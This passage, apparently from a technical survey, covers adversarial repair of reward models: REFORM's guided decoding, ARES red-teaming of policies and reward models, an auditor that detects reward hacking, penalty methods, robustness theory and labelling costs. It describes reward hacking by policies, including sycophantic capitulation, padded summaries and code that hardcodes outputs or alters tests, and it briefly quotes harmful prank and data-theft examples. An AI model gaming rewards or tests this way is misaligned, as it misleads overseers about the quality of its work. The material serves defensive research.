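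*Learning What to Fail On* (2026), which concerns text classifiers, groups confirmed failures by similarity and trains a selection program to choose how many to draw from each group within a fixed budget. The classifier trains on these failures together with the original data, and the program learns which groups are worth including from the classifier's performance on a validation set. With a reward model, a developer could approximate this manually by capping the number of failures from each group, training with two or three different caps, and comparing the resulting policies.

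### Guided decoding

Some failures already come paired with another response. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2025) start from pairs in the existing dataset and look for a new version of one response that reverses the ranking. Their method, REFORM, uses guided decoding, in which a second score influences each word a language model chooses.

To find good responses that score too low, REFORM uses a policy π that has learned to write the preferred kind of response. At each position it takes the policy's five most likely next tokens, adds each in turn to the text so far, and has the reward model score the result. It favours the token v with the highest value of

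−r(x, y_so far + v) + α · ln π(v | x, y_so far)

where α sets how much fluency counts. To find bad responses that score too high, it uses a policy π⁻ trained on the same pairs with the labels swapped, and favours the token with the highest value of

r(x, y_so far + v) + α · ln π⁻(v | x, y_so far)

In the paper, the first formula has the opposite sign on the fluency term, which would favour unlikely words, but the accompanying code favours likely ones. The code also converts both terms to probabilities, adds them and samples from the result instead of always taking the top token.

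In this invented step of the search for a low-scoring good response, the policy has written "I can't help with". Three of its candidates follow.

| Next word | Probability | Score with this word | Total at α = 0.5 | Total at α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that | 0.70 | 1.0 | −1.18 | **−1.36** |
| this | 0.25 | 0.8 | −1.49 | −2.19 |
| such | 0.05 | −0.5 | **−1.00** | −2.50 |

At α = 0.5, the search picks the unusual word because the reward model gives it a low score. At α = 1, it produces the ordinary sentence. The reward model was trained only on complete responses, so its scores for partial sentences are only approximate, though earlier work had found them usable.

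A rewritten response counts as a failure if it reverses the reward model's ranking against the other response in the original pair, and it then replaces the response it came from. The search covers only the 5 per cent of pairs with the lowest training loss, which the reward model ranks most confidently. Pathmanathan and Huang choose these because their earlier work found that such pairs have the most influence on what a reward model learns. These pairs probably also have the clearest labels, which should help the original label stay correct after a response is rewritten.

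Pathmanathan and Huang did not use human labelling because of its cost, but suggested it as an improvement. Their examples show why it would help. In one, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The search produced a rambling refusal full of garbled words. The reward model gave it −3.6, and gave a suggestion of dirt or cat litter 0.7. In the new training pair, the refusal is labelled as better. A reviewer might agree, but would probably correct the garbled words first, because otherwise the pair also teaches the reward model to tolerate them. Pathmanathan and Huang reply that the KL penalty keeps a policy from writing like that. In another example, a user asks how to steal personal data. Misspelt instructions scored 6.0, and the response labelled as better also explains how to commit the crime. The label is defensible, since the misspelt version is worse, but a reviewer would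 surely have supplied a refusal as the better response.

### What REFORM changed

The experiments used two safety datasets, Anthropic's Helpful–Harmless set with 42,537 training pairs and PKU BeaverTails with about 74,000. The main reward model was Mistral 7B, with some tests on Qwen 2.5 14B. REFORM enlarged each dataset by 10 per cent, adding exactly two new pairs for each pair selected. This is surprising because the search for overrated bad responses did not always succeed. Considering ten candidate tokens instead of five found more of these responses but made the text less readable.

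Guided decoding was better at finding good responses that scored too low than random edits or prompting a language model to change named attributes. It did about as well as the other methods at finding bad responses that scored too high. Gemini 2.5 and GPT-4 judged whether the new responses were still good or bad as intended.

Pathmanathan and Huang then altered the test responses in four ways: padding them with extra words, capitalising harmful words, repeating harmful words and misspelling them. On average, the REFORM reward models lost less ranking accuracy than ordinary ones or models trained with RRM, which used eight times the original data. However, REFORM did slightly worse on capitalisation. In the 2026 conference version, Pathmanathan and Huang report an average improvement in robustness of 35 to 45 per cent. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because the four alterations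 resemble what the search itself produces, and its published examples include capitalised words, padding and misspellings.

Accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3 to 62.7 per cent on the Anthropic data and from 68.8 to 67.0 on BeaverTails. Each test set had 512 pairs, which gives a standard error of about two points, so either drop could be due to chance. On BeaverTails, policies trained against the repaired model were slightly less harmful and just as readable, though some of their responses were a little less varied.

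### Retraining from scratch or fine-tuning

Fine-tuning the existing reward model on the new pairs takes much less compute than training a new one from scratch. In REFORM, the accuracy on ordinary BeaverTails pairs shows that the saving wasn't worth it.

| Reward model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original | 68.8% |
| Trained from scratch on old and new pairs | 67.0% |
| Fine-tuned on new pairs only | 51.5% |
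| Fine-tuned on new pairs, with a penalty for changing its internal representations | 52.3% |

The fine-tuned models did little better than guessing. Training only on failures does nothing to preserve the rankings a model already had right, and the loss makes this worse. It weights each pair by 1 − P, where P is the probability the model gives to the correct label. A failure that the model ranks the wrong way by two points has P = 0.12 and a weight of 0.88. An ordinary pair that it ranks the right way by three points has a weight of 0.05, so the failure gets about 18 times the weight.

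The trouble may come more from leaving out the old data than from fine-tuning itself. In *ARES*, Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned an existing reward model on failures mixed with general preference data, and its accuracy on ordinary chat and reasoning hardly changed. If training from scratch costs too much, fine-tuning on this kind of mixture is the option to try.

After several rounds, developers must also decide whether to keep training on the earlier finds. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, compared three sets of training data over four rounds of ordinary feedback: the latest round alone, a constant-size sample from all rounds, and all the data so far. They retrained the reward model from the same base each time, and using all the data worked best. A 7-billion-parameter reward model supplied the labels, and the models under test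 had only 70 to 410 million parameters. None of the data came from an adversary, but keeping all the finds seems even more important with adversarial data, since a later round may contain no example of a fault that earlier retraining fixed.

Wolf and colleagues also found that a new reward model may not fix a policy that has already over-optimised the old one. Policies carried over from the previous round still had average true scores of zero or below in the third and fourth rounds. Restarting the policy from its state before reinforcement learning was the most reliable choice, though it discards whatever the policy had properly learned.

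### Repairing the policy along with the reward model

A policy that already behaves badly in the cases that fooled the reward model needs training on those cases too. ARES repairs both the policy and the reward model. An 8-billion-parameter model without safety training writes harmful requests by combining a topic, a persona, a goal and a tactic. For example, a digital forensics expert might ask for a realistic deepfake, supposedly to show to a jury. The same model writes a harmful answer and a safe one. ARES then checks whether the policy gives a harmful answer of its own and whether the reward model scores harmful answers too highly.

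| Policy gives a harmful answer | Reward model overrates harm | Liang and colleagues use the case to repair |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | The reward model |
| Yes | No | The policy |
| Yes | Yes | Both |

Successful ingredients and others from the same category become more likely to appear in later requests. Liang and colleagues repair the reward model first, because the policy then trains on its scores. In both stages, they mix the failures with general preference data and with harmless requests that only sound dangerous, so the models don't learn to reject everything suspicious.

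Liang and colleagues tested this on a small policy, Qwen3-1.7B, with a 4-billion-parameter reward model. The middle column of results comes from the same two-stage repair with 10,800 general safety pairs instead of their own 4,000 cases.

| Measure | Before repair | General safety data | ARES |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe answers, StrongReject | 79% | 94% | 97% |
| Safe answers, HarmBench | 75% | 88% | 95% |
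| Harmless requests refused | 7% | 9% | 10% |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 48% | 61% | 56% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 80% | 77% | 82% |
| Truthfulness (TruthfulQA) | 75% | 71% | 73% |

The policy became much safer but slightly more likely to refuse harmless requests. Its general knowledge score rose from 48 to 56 per cent, but this mostly reversed a drop during earlier helpfulness training, since the original model had scored 57.

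Repairing the reward model seems to have helped a good deal. When Liang and colleagues repaired only the policy, using 3,000 cases, the policy answered 86 per cent of the HarmBench requests safely. When they repaired both the policy and the reward model, using only 2,000 cases, it answered 91 per cent safely. The reward model's accuracy rose from 78.7 to 94.8 per cent on one set of adversarial safety questions, but fell from 95.2 to 93.4 per cent on harmless requests that sound dangerous.

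A second search with ARES succeeded in 4.3 per cent of attempts, down from 63.5 per cent. Liang and colleagues describe the remaining cases as ambiguous and argue that removing them would make the policy refuse too much. They may be right, but the second search drew on the same list of topics, personas, goals and tactics, so its result is weak evidence about requests outside the list.

Three security researchers checked only a sample of 100 responses that a model had graded. They agreed with every "safe" verdict and with 96 per cent of the "unsafe" ones. This is good agreement, but a flat refusal is nearly always the right answer in this task, and similar agreement would be harder to reach on questions about writing or medicine.

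### Signs of overfitting

A retrained reward model will nearly always rank the added pairs correctly because it was trained on them. Developers need other evidence to tell whether retraining corrected the underlying fault or the model only memorised those pairs.

The retrained reward model should be tested on new cases of the same fault. If it scores the rice answer correctly but still overrates an answer about mushrooms because it cites an invented expert, it has learned too little. The test cases should come from groups of failures that were kept out of training, because a random split puts near-copies of the training cases into the test set.

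**Good responses that share a feature with the failures** may lose points after retraining. If sound answers that cite real experts now score lower, the reward model has overgeneralised from the failures. ARES shows how large this effect can be. Its repaired policy refused 19 per cent of harmless requests when the training mixture left out harmless requests, compared with 10 per cent when it included them. The version trained without them also did better on StrongReject, with 99 per cent safe answers, so a developer who measured only safety would have preferred it.

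A fall in accuracy on ordinary test pairs, like the one in REFORM's fine-tuned models, is unmistakable, but steady accuracy is less informative. Baldo and colleagues' retrained reward model scored 78.6 per cent on such pairs, compared with 78.5 per cent for the original, yet a policy still learned to exploit the retrained model, mostly through new behaviours.

Briefly training a policy against the new reward model, then scoring the policy with a separate judge, can reveal harm that no test on pairs can. In Baldo and colleagues' test, the scores the policy got from the retrained reward model kept rising, while a separate judge's ratings rose at first and then fell.

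### Discounting suspicious rewards

Retraining changes the reward model's scores everywhere. An alternative is to keep the reward model unchanged and reduce the reward for responses that look like exploits. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, compared the two approaches using failures from one adversary.

Their adversary, the hacker, is a language model that trains against a frozen reward model. A second network, the auditor, reads the reward model's activations in the layer just before the score and estimates the probability A that a response is genuine. The idea is that two responses with the same score can look quite different inside the reward model. The hacker earns

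r(x, y) + 0.5 · ln A

minus a KL penalty. If the auditor is 90 per cent sure that a response is genuine, the hacker loses 0.05 points, and if the auditor gives it a 1 per cent chance, the hacker loses 2.3. The hacker therefore learns exploits that the auditor misses, and the auditor trains on those in turn. To keep either from running away with the game, the auditor at first updates once for every five updates of the hacker, and later only when the hacker is evading it. A store of up to 1,000 past exploits keeps the auditor from forgetting old tricks.

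The auditor needs examples of both kinds. Genuine ones are preferred responses from the original dataset. For exploits, Beigi and colleagues don't ask people but calculate a suspicion score

S = (1 − C) · G

where G measures how far the hacker's response outscores the preferred one, relative to the gap in the original pair. C compares two directions in the reward model's activations, from the rejected response to the preferred one and from the rejected response to the hacker's. It is 1 when they coincide. Suppose the rejected response scores 0.6, the preferred one 0.8 and the hacker's 1.0. Then G is 1. If C is 0.9, the response seems to be better in the usual way and S is only 0.1. If C is 0.1, it earned its points in some other way and S is 0.9. When Beigi and colleagues dropped C and used G alone, detection became only slightly worse.

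After this contest, the auditor is frozen and the actual policy trains on the discounted reward

r(x, y) · A^γ

with γ set to 2 or 3. At γ = 2, a score of 0.9 shrinks to 0.71 if A is 0.89 and to 0.04 if A is 0.21, which are the auditor's average verdicts on genuine responses and exploits. The formula makes sense only when scores are positive. A suspicious response with a score of −4 would rise to −0.18, a reward for looking suspicious. The average scores that Beigi and colleagues report are around 0.9, which suggests a scale from 0 to 1, but a developer whose reward model has no natural zero would have to rescale it first.

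### Retraining and discounting compared

Beigi and colleagues tested three kinds of reward hacking. Sycophancy means putting agreement with users ahead of accuracy, which in these tests meant giving up a correct answer when the user objected. Length bias means padding a summary. Code gaming means passing visible tests by writing the expected outputs into the program or altering the tests. The results below are for Llama-3.1-8B. The second figure in each cell measures usefulness, either as a helpfulness score, as overlap with a reference summary, or as the percentage of programs that pass hidden tests.

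| Training | Sycophancy; helpfulness | Summary length in tokens; overlap | Code gaming; hidden tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 34.1%; 44.8 | 142; 22.8 | 3.8%; 31.6% |
| Ordinary reward model | 67.6%; 79.2 | 341; 24.1 | 56.9%; 37.1% |
| Reward model retrained on the hacker's finds | 43.1%; 70.4 | 184; 23.8 | 32.3%; 36.8% |
| Auditor | 36.4%; 78.6 | 157; 25.0 | 18.4%; 38.4% |

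Retraining removed about three quarters of the sycophancy that ordinary training had added, but it lowered helpfulness by nearly nine points. The auditor removed over 90 per cent and lowered helpfulness by less than one point. Both methods removed less of the increase in code gaming. Retraining removed just under half of it, and the auditor removed a little under three quarters. The other two policy models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, showed the same pattern.

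Beigi and colleagues explain the difference by calling retraining a one-time fix and the auditor a continuous check. But the auditor is also frozen during policy training, so a policy could learn to evade it. A likelier reason is that the auditor only has to recognise exploits, while a retrained reward model must learn the new cases without getting worse at scoring everything else. The reward model was also retrained only once, while the auditor went through many exchanges with the hacker. Repeated rounds of search and retraining might have closed some of the gap.

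The auditor misclassified 4 to 7 per cent of genuine responses and 5 to 9 per cent of exploits. Genuine responses kept about 80 per cent of their reward on average, and exploits kept 5 to 7 per cent. The auditor also works best on the kinds of failure it was trained on. An auditor trained on sycophancy cut the average summary from 347 to 178 tokens, but reduced code gaming only from 61.3 to 48.2 per cent.

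### Which repair to use

A discount can only lower a reward, so it can't help when a good response scores too low. For example, once a reviewer had corrected REFORM's garbled refusals, the reward model would need to be retrained on them. Retraining is also better when people use the reward model for other tasks, such as ranking answers or selecting training data, unless they are willing to run the auditor there too. If a program computes the reward, developers can often fix the program directly and need neither method.

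Discounting is quicker to apply than retraining and easier to undo. It suits a fault that appears during a training run, before anyone has collected and reviewed enough pairs. Baldo and colleagues built a version for this purpose called Dynalize, which needs no access to the reward model's activations. Every five training steps, a language model reads 32 of the policy's responses with their scores and may describe one new bad habit that the reward model seems to encourage. A second model checks every later response for the habits described so far, and the policy loses half a point for each one found.

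With the reward model alone, the counselling policy's quality peaked at 3.69 on a scale from 1 to 6, then fell to an average of 3.39 over the last quarter of training. With the penalties, the average over the same steps was 3.84. In a story-writing task without penalties, almost every story ended up containing the word "galactic". Like online feedback, this method can't penalise a habit until the policy shows it.

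Nobody reviewed the penalties before they took effect, but people easily could have. The counselling run produced 20, each one or two sentences long. A psychologist could read them all in a few minutes and might strike out a few, such as the one against reassuring a patient that an exercise won't be a burden. That is far less work than labelling 15,000 pairs. However, a badly worded penalty affects every response that matches it, just as a wrong verdict on a large group of duplicates affects the whole group.

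Penalties and retraining can work together. Penalties improved the counselling policy even when Baldo and colleagues trained it against the retrained reward model. It would be sensible to discount suspected exploits during a run, send them for review, and add the confirmed ones to the dataset before the next run. This is less convenient with an auditor like the one Beigi and colleagues built, because it depends on one reward model's activations. Retraining changes those activations, so each new reward model would probably need a new auditor, whereas a penalty written in words still applies.

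## What the procedure costs and when it becomes unaffordable

Leike and colleagues warned in 2018 that even if adversarial training works, it might push the data requirements "beyond affordable limits". They did not specify those limits, but they wanted aligned agents to cost no more to train than other agents, because a higher cost gives developers a reason to build the other kind. By that standard, the procedure could be too expensive even if a developer could afford it. In a footnote about another source of feedback, they considered spending about $50 million to annotate 500,000 hours of films, assuming ten hours of work per hour of film at $10 an hour.

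Several things can raise the cost:

- Real failures become rarer as the reward model improves, so reviewers read more candidates to find each one.
- The remaining failures are subtler and take longer to judge.
- A repair can create new failures, as when a reward model learns to mark down every answer that mentions experts.
- Learning to handle inputs that an adversary chooses may take more examples than learning to handle ordinary ones, even if every label is correct.

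Only the last of these has a mathematical proof behind it, and the proof concerns a much simpler problem than reward modelling.

### Why robust learning can need more examples

In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) studied a task with two classes, +1 and −1. Each example x is a list of d numbers, made from a hidden list θ and random noise:

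x = y·θ + noise

where y is the class. The entries of θ are about 1 in size, and the noise on each entry has a standard deviation σ of up to a constant times d^(1/4). When d is large, each entry is mostly noise, but a classifier can add up the weak evidence from all of them.

A simple learner reverses the signs of the examples from class −1, averages all the examples into a list of weights w, and classifies a new x by the sign of w·x. Schmidt and colleagues proved that this learner reaches at least 99 per cent accuracy from a single labelled example. If an adversary can change each of the d entries of x by up to ε, the learner still reaches 99 per cent accuracy with about ε²√d examples. With fewer than about ε²√d / log d, no learner of any kind does noticeably better than guessing. Both results leave out constant factors, but they show that making d four times as large roughly doubles the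 number of examples needed.

The next table gives a worked example with d = 10,000, σ = 5 and ε = 0.25, where every entry of θ is 1 or −1.

| Examples averaged | Average score in favour of the right class | Most the adversary can subtract | Errors under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 10,200 | 53% |
| 4 | 10,000 | 5,400 | 0.04% |

The adversary can subtract ε times the sum of the absolute weights from the score. With one example, the weights are mostly noise, which increases that sum without increasing the average score. Averaging more examples reduces the noise. If d is 100 million and σ is 50, one example is enough for ordinary accuracy, but this learner needs about 120 examples to be right 99 per cent of the time under attack.

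To prove that no learner can avoid this, suppose a learner makes the best possible use of its n examples and arrives at an estimate z of the hidden list. Based on these examples, new ones from class +1 scatter around z, and those from class −1 scatter equally widely around −z. If no entry of z is larger than ε, the adversary can subtract z from every positive example and add it to every negative one. Both classes then scatter around zero, and the learner can't distinguish them. The entries of z grow in proportion to √(n/(σ² + n)), so the attack works until n is large enough. A bigger network or more computation doesn't help, because the examples don't contain the missing information.

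The gap does not exist for every kind of data. In a second data model, every entry is exactly 1 or −1, so rounding each entry to the nearer of the two removes any change smaller than 1. One example is then enough for robust accuracy too.

Schmidt and colleagues also tested a neural network on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs. It resisted attacks on nearly all its training images but on only 47 per cent of new ones. Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap*, proved that for similar models extra data can widen the gap between robust and ordinary accuracy before narrowing it.

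### Whether the extra examples need labels

Two papers from 2019 argued that most of the extra examples can be unlabelled. They used nearly the same method. A developer trains an ordinary classifier on a few labelled examples, uses it to guess labels for a large unlabelled pool, and runs adversarial training on the pool with those guesses.

In the Gaussian task, Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues proved in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this needs only as many labels as ordinary accuracy does. Uesato, Alayrac and colleagues proved in *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) that one label can be enough. The total number of examples stays the same up to a constant factor. The method works despite wrong guesses because the average over many guessed labels still points towards θ, while the noise cancels out.

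It also worked on photographs. The best supervised method that Uesato and colleagues tested, trained on 4,000 labelled CIFAR-10 images, correctly classified 32.5 per cent of attacked images. Adding 32,000 unlabelled images raised this to 54.1 per cent, and using their true labels would have given 55.5 per cent. When Carmon and colleagues added 531,000 images of house numbers to a labelled set of 73,000, using true labels for the added images instead of guessed ones improved robust accuracy by at most one percentage point.

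*Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data* (Zhai, Cai and colleagues, 2019) explained such results by splitting robust error into ordinary error, which takes labels to reduce, and instability, which means that the prediction changes when the input changes slightly. A developer can measure and reduce instability without knowing the right answer.

Some of this carries over to reward models. Paraphrasing an answer or renaming the variables in a program should not change its quality, so a developer can train the reward model to give both versions the same score without asking anyone to label them. But a person has to label edits that should change the score, such as changing "5 mg" to "50 mg".

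Guessed labels are also riskier for reward models than in the Gaussian task, where the first classifier's mistakes are scattered and mostly cancel out. A reward model that overrates answers citing experts will make the same mistake throughout the unlabelled pool, and training on its guesses would reinforce it. Irrelevant data also increases the size of the pool needed. Carmon and colleagues showed that if only a share α of the pool is relevant, training needs 1/α times as many relevant examples. The whole pool must then be 1/α² times as large, or four times as large if half of it is irrelevant.

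The lower bound is even harder to transfer, because text has no obvious equivalent of d and a policy can write answers far from any acceptable one. Reward models also start from language models that have already learned a great deal. Leike and colleagues thought that systems with broad abilities might already have concepts close to what users want, and so need much less feedback. The theorem shows that robustness can require far more data, but it can't be used to estimate how much more a reward model would need.

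### Twenty rounds of adversarial data

Most earlier projects that collected adversarial examples from people stopped after one to three rounds. Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, ran 20. The task was to decide whether a sentence follows from a paragraph, and the researchers kept it small by using only ten paragraphs. Crowd workers wrote 550 sentences per round under each of three conditions: no model to fool, a fixed model, and a model that the researchers retrained after every round. Workers earned a bonus for each verified sentence that fooled the model.

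At least three other workers labelled every sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted, and the researchers kept the sentence only if four of the five agreed. In the condition with the retrained model, they kept 6,911 of 11,000 sentences. That comes to at least 4.8 labels per sentence kept.

For the first four rounds, ordinary data produced the most accurate classifier. Its accuracy then levelled off, while classifiers trained on adversarial data kept improving. After 20 rounds, the classifier trained on data from the retrained condition made 26 per cent fewer errors than the one trained on ordinary data. It was right 84.4 per cent of the time, compared with 93.2 per cent for people.

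Adversarial examples cost about twice as much each as ordinary ones, but Wallace and colleagues still considered them better value because more ordinary data would have added little. But someone who could afford only four rounds would have done better with ordinary data at half the price.

Workers fooled the retrained model less and less often over the 20 rounds, so failures became rarer. But the benefit was limited to the ten paragraphs. On two other test sets, the classifiers from all three conditions did about as well as the model they had started from. The experiment used a small language model from 2019 and a yes-or-no question, so the number of rounds may be different for a reward model. Still, the results suggest that a search on one topic may have to start again on the next.

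Larger reward models may reduce the number of failures to repair. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) trained seven reward models on the same 26 million preference pairs. One benchmark includes pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. On these pairs, accuracy rose from 54.8 per cent for the Qwen-based model with 0.6 billion parameters to 70.1 per cent for the one with 8 billion, and from 57.8 per cent for the Llama-based model with 1 billion to 86.5 per cent for the one with 8 billion. But these are fixed pairs that test a known bias, and size gave little protection against an adversary that could adapt. TOMPA later attacked the two 8-billion-parameter models, and nearly all its gibberish outscored GPT-5's answers.

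### Label prices

Published prices for a human label vary by a factor of almost 20. Liu and colleagues estimated $0.10 to $0.70 for each preference pair. Fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, taking between 10 seconds and 5 minutes per pair. Some were authors who worked unpaid, so a company that paid all its annotators might spend more.

*Human or Synthetic?* (2026) estimates the current cost of commissioning human preference data, counting only annotators' labour, and compares it with the cost of using a model to generate and label conversations. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) reports prices for a simpler task, detecting hate speech in TikTok comments.

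| Source | Task | Human label | Model label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | Choose the better response, with search and AI tools | $0.10–0.70 | About $0.05 (assumed) |
| *Human or Synthetic?* | Choose the better response | $1.30–1.55 | $0.010–0.019, including the responses |
| *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* | Decide whether a comment is hateful | $0.083 | $0.001 |

These prices are all for non-specialists, on tasks without text that an adversary wrote to mislead. Harder material takes much longer to label. Annotators in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025) took an average of 419 seconds to rank two long answers to a deliberately difficult question, which costs $2.33 per label at an assumed wage of $20 an hour.

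### A cost formula

Suppose the developers want F confirmed failures from a round. The cost of the round is

C + [F / (p·s)] · k · (m/60) · w

where

- C is the cost of computation for the search and the retraining;
- p is the share of candidates that are real failures;
- s is the share of real failures that the reviewers accept;
- k is the average number of reviews per candidate;
- m is the number of minutes per review;
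- w is the reviewers' hourly pay.

People have to review F/(p·s) candidates. If p halves, both the number of candidates and the cost of reviewing them double. The cost of the procedure is the sum of the costs of all rounds.

Repairs can introduce new faults, which add to F. If each repair creates r new faults on average, and each of those also needs a repair, the expected total is 1/(1 − r) times the original number. This multiplier is 1.25 at r = 0.2 and 10 at r = 0.9, and it grows without limit as r approaches 1.

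### A cheap case

This example assumes two rounds with 1,000 confirmed failures each, about the number that Adv-RM added per round. The failures are easy to recognise, such as answers without punctuation or with gibberish in the middle. One reviewer spends a minute on each candidate, earns $20 an hour and recognises 90 per cent of the real failures. Real failures make up 80 per cent of the candidates in the first round and 40 per cent in the second. All these values are assumptions, but the price they give, $0.33 per label, is within the range that Liu and colleagues gave.

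Reviewing 1,389 candidates in the first round and 2,778 in the second costs about $1,400. Adv-RM's two rounds took 448 more GPU hours than ordinary training, which adds about $900 at an assumed $2 an hour. The total is about $2,300. If each label cost $1.55, the highest price in the table, the total would be about $7,400.

Liu and colleagues estimated that $50,000 would buy enough preference data to train a reward model as good as the best earlier open one. Two rounds of adversarial repair would add 5 to 15 per cent to that, so the 2018 warning does not apply at this price.

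### An unaffordable case

Now suppose, again with assumed figures, that the reward model scores detailed medical advice and the reviewers are doctors. Each review takes 30 minutes and, at $150 an hour, costs $75. Two doctors must accept a case before it enters the dataset, but the second sees only the cases that the first accepted. Each doctor recognises 90 per cent of real failures and wrongly accepts 10 per cent of the other candidates. The share of candidates that are real failures starts at 40 per cent and halves every round.

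| Round | Real failures among candidates | Candidates | Reviews | Cost of 1,000 confirmed failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 3,086 | 4,383 | $0.33 million |
| 2 | 20% | 6,173 | 7,778 | $0.58 million |
| 3 | 10% | 12,346 | 14,568 | $1.09 million |
| 4 | 5% | 24,691 | 28,148 | $2.11 million |
| 5 | 2.5% | 49,383 | 55,309 | $4.15 million |

The five rounds cost about $8.3 million and take 55,000 hours of doctors' time, and half of that goes on the last round. This is more than a university group could afford. A large AI company could pay it for one field of medicine but might hesitate to repeat the procedure for law, engineering and every other specialist field.

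The fifth round is inaccurate as well as expensive. The two doctors accept the 1,000 real failures but also wrongly accept about 480 other cases, so nearly a third of the new labels are wrong. A third doctor would remove most of these errors but raise the cost again.

Demonstrating that almost no failures remain costs far more than repairing the known ones. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than one answer in a million is unacceptable, testers need about three million independent answers with no failure among them. At $75 each, these would cost $225 million. Importance sampling cut the number of samples by a factor of 10 to 20 in tests by Angell and colleagues. A similar reduction here would still leave a cost of $11 million to $23 million, which the developers would have to pay again after every retraining.

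Finding a reward model's common failures is affordable in most fields, but showing that a very rare and very harmful failure is absent is too expensive with human labels alone. The 2018 warning matters most for such failures, because Leike and colleagues wanted agents to avoid some outcomes altogether.

### When to stop paying

After each round, developers can calculate the cost of finding one more confirmed failure. In the medical example, it rises from $330 to $4,150. They should stop when this cost exceeds what the repair is worth, which depends on how much harm the failure could do and how easily a policy would reach it.

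Liu and colleagues suggest stopping when another million curated pairs raises the average benchmark score by less than a chosen amount, such as 0.3 points. This rule is reasonable for ordinary preference data but not for adversarial repairs. Adv-RM's repair, for instance, made policy training much more stable but hardly changed the benchmark score. A better measure is how much more work a fresh adversary needs to find a failure after a round of repair than before it.

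### Labels from rules and models

A rule that labels every adversarial response as the worse one costs nothing. Bukharin and colleagues used such a rule, and REFORM also did without human labels to save money. In the cheap case, however, the rule saves only about $1,400, and a reviewer would catch the candidates that aren't failures. The rule would save far more in the medical case, but it would be less reliable there, mislabelling 60 per cent of the candidates in the first round and nearly all of them in the fifth.

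At the prices in *Human or Synthetic?*, a human preference pair costs 70 to 150 times as much as a synthetic one, so $10,000 would buy about 7,000 human pairs or more than half a million synthetic ones.

Liu and colleagues measured how much this saving reduces accuracy. They relabelled their human-verified pairs in four ways and counted how often the new labels matched the originals.

| Who labelled | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
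|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human curation | 87% | 77% |
| The same, with similar human-labelled examples in the prompt | 93% | 84% |

The comparison somewhat favours the combined methods, because the original annotators had also used AI tools. But training gave a similar result. Filtering new data with models alone raised the reward model's average benchmark score by 0.1 points, while filtering with people raised the score by 2.3.

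Rushing human reviewers saves less than it seems to. When annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, their labels improved the reward model by 0.4 points. When they also had guidelines for each pair, a search engine, and AI models to check facts and run code, their labels improved it by 3.2 points. Each setup used different data, which alone could account for up to 0.6 points, so the rushed labels may not have improved the model at all.

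### Several pairs from one review

A reviewer who has read a case carefully can mark its faulty phrases, and a program can turn each mark into a training pair. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, marking phrases in both answers took 455 seconds, only 9 per cent longer than ranking the answers. The marks yielded 10.4 pairs on average, compared with one from a ranking, so the time per pair fell from 419 seconds to 44.

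The ten pairs contain less than ten times the information of one pair, because they all come from the same question and the same person's judgement. Survey statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of answers in a group, v, by 1 + (v − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation within the group. Ten pairs with a correlation of 0.5 are worth about 1.8 independent pairs. A wrong mark also produces several wrong labels. Adv-RM's results got worse beyond about 1,000 similar pairs, which is another reason to prefer a few variants of many cases to many variants of a few.

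### Choosing what people label

Labelling cost is proportional to the number of labels. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, 530 human labels in the active-learning condition cost $44, while the full set of 3,800 cost $316. The saving is worthwhile only if the selected labels are more informative than average.

Liu and colleagues looked for new pairs near known mistakes. They tested the current reward model on human-labelled pairs and recorded the probability P it gave to the correct label. For each pair it got wrong, they retrieved up to eight similar unlabelled pairs. For each pair it got right, they retrieved 8 × (1 − P), rounded up, so a pair with P = 0.7 led to three new pairs and one with P = 0.95 led to one. Models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled pairs as examples.

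This method finds more cases of known faults but is unlikely to find faults unlike any in the human-labelled set. Adding even a small random sample is the simplest protection.

### Human–AI curation at scale

The full Skywork-Reward-V2 procedure combines these savings. It started with 40 million public preference pairs and kept 26 million. In eight rounds of the first stage, people verified a small set, models labelled a larger one with those verified pairs as guidance, and the reward model's mistakes determined what to label next. The second stage handled the remaining tens of millions of pairs without people. The total cost is approximately

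(human labels × price) + (guided model labels × price) + (automatic checks × price)

with assumed prices of $0.50, $0.05 and $0.01. Liu and colleagues give an example in which $25,000 of a $50,000 budget pays for 50,000 human labels, and the rest pays for 500,000 guided model labels and several million automatic checks. The guided labels alone would use up the second $25,000. An allocation that fits the budget is 50,000 human labels, 200,000 guided labels and 1.5 million automatic checks.

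This is good value for training an ordinary reward model, but it has a serious gap as a way to find failures. In the second stage, a pair can enter the dataset without a new label if its existing label agrees with both the current reward model and a second one trained only on human-verified pairs. If both models overrate answers that cite experts, for example, a pair whose label wrongly favors such an answer passes both checks.

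The first stage has a similar weakness. Annotators prioritized objective questions with little controversy and discarded pairs they couldn't judge. This made the labels more consistent but left less human attention for doubtful cases, where people and reward models are both likely to err. Liu and colleagues also acknowledge that their fixed guidelines may not capture minority preferences.

### A model as the first reviewer

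When reviews are expensive, the most useful saving comes from having a model discard obvious non-failures before a person sees them. Suppose that in the fifth medical round a model rejects 90 per cent of the non-failures, but also 20 per cent of the real failures. To get 1,000 confirmed failures, the search then has to produce 61,700 candidates instead of 49,400, but doctors review only about 7,250 of them.

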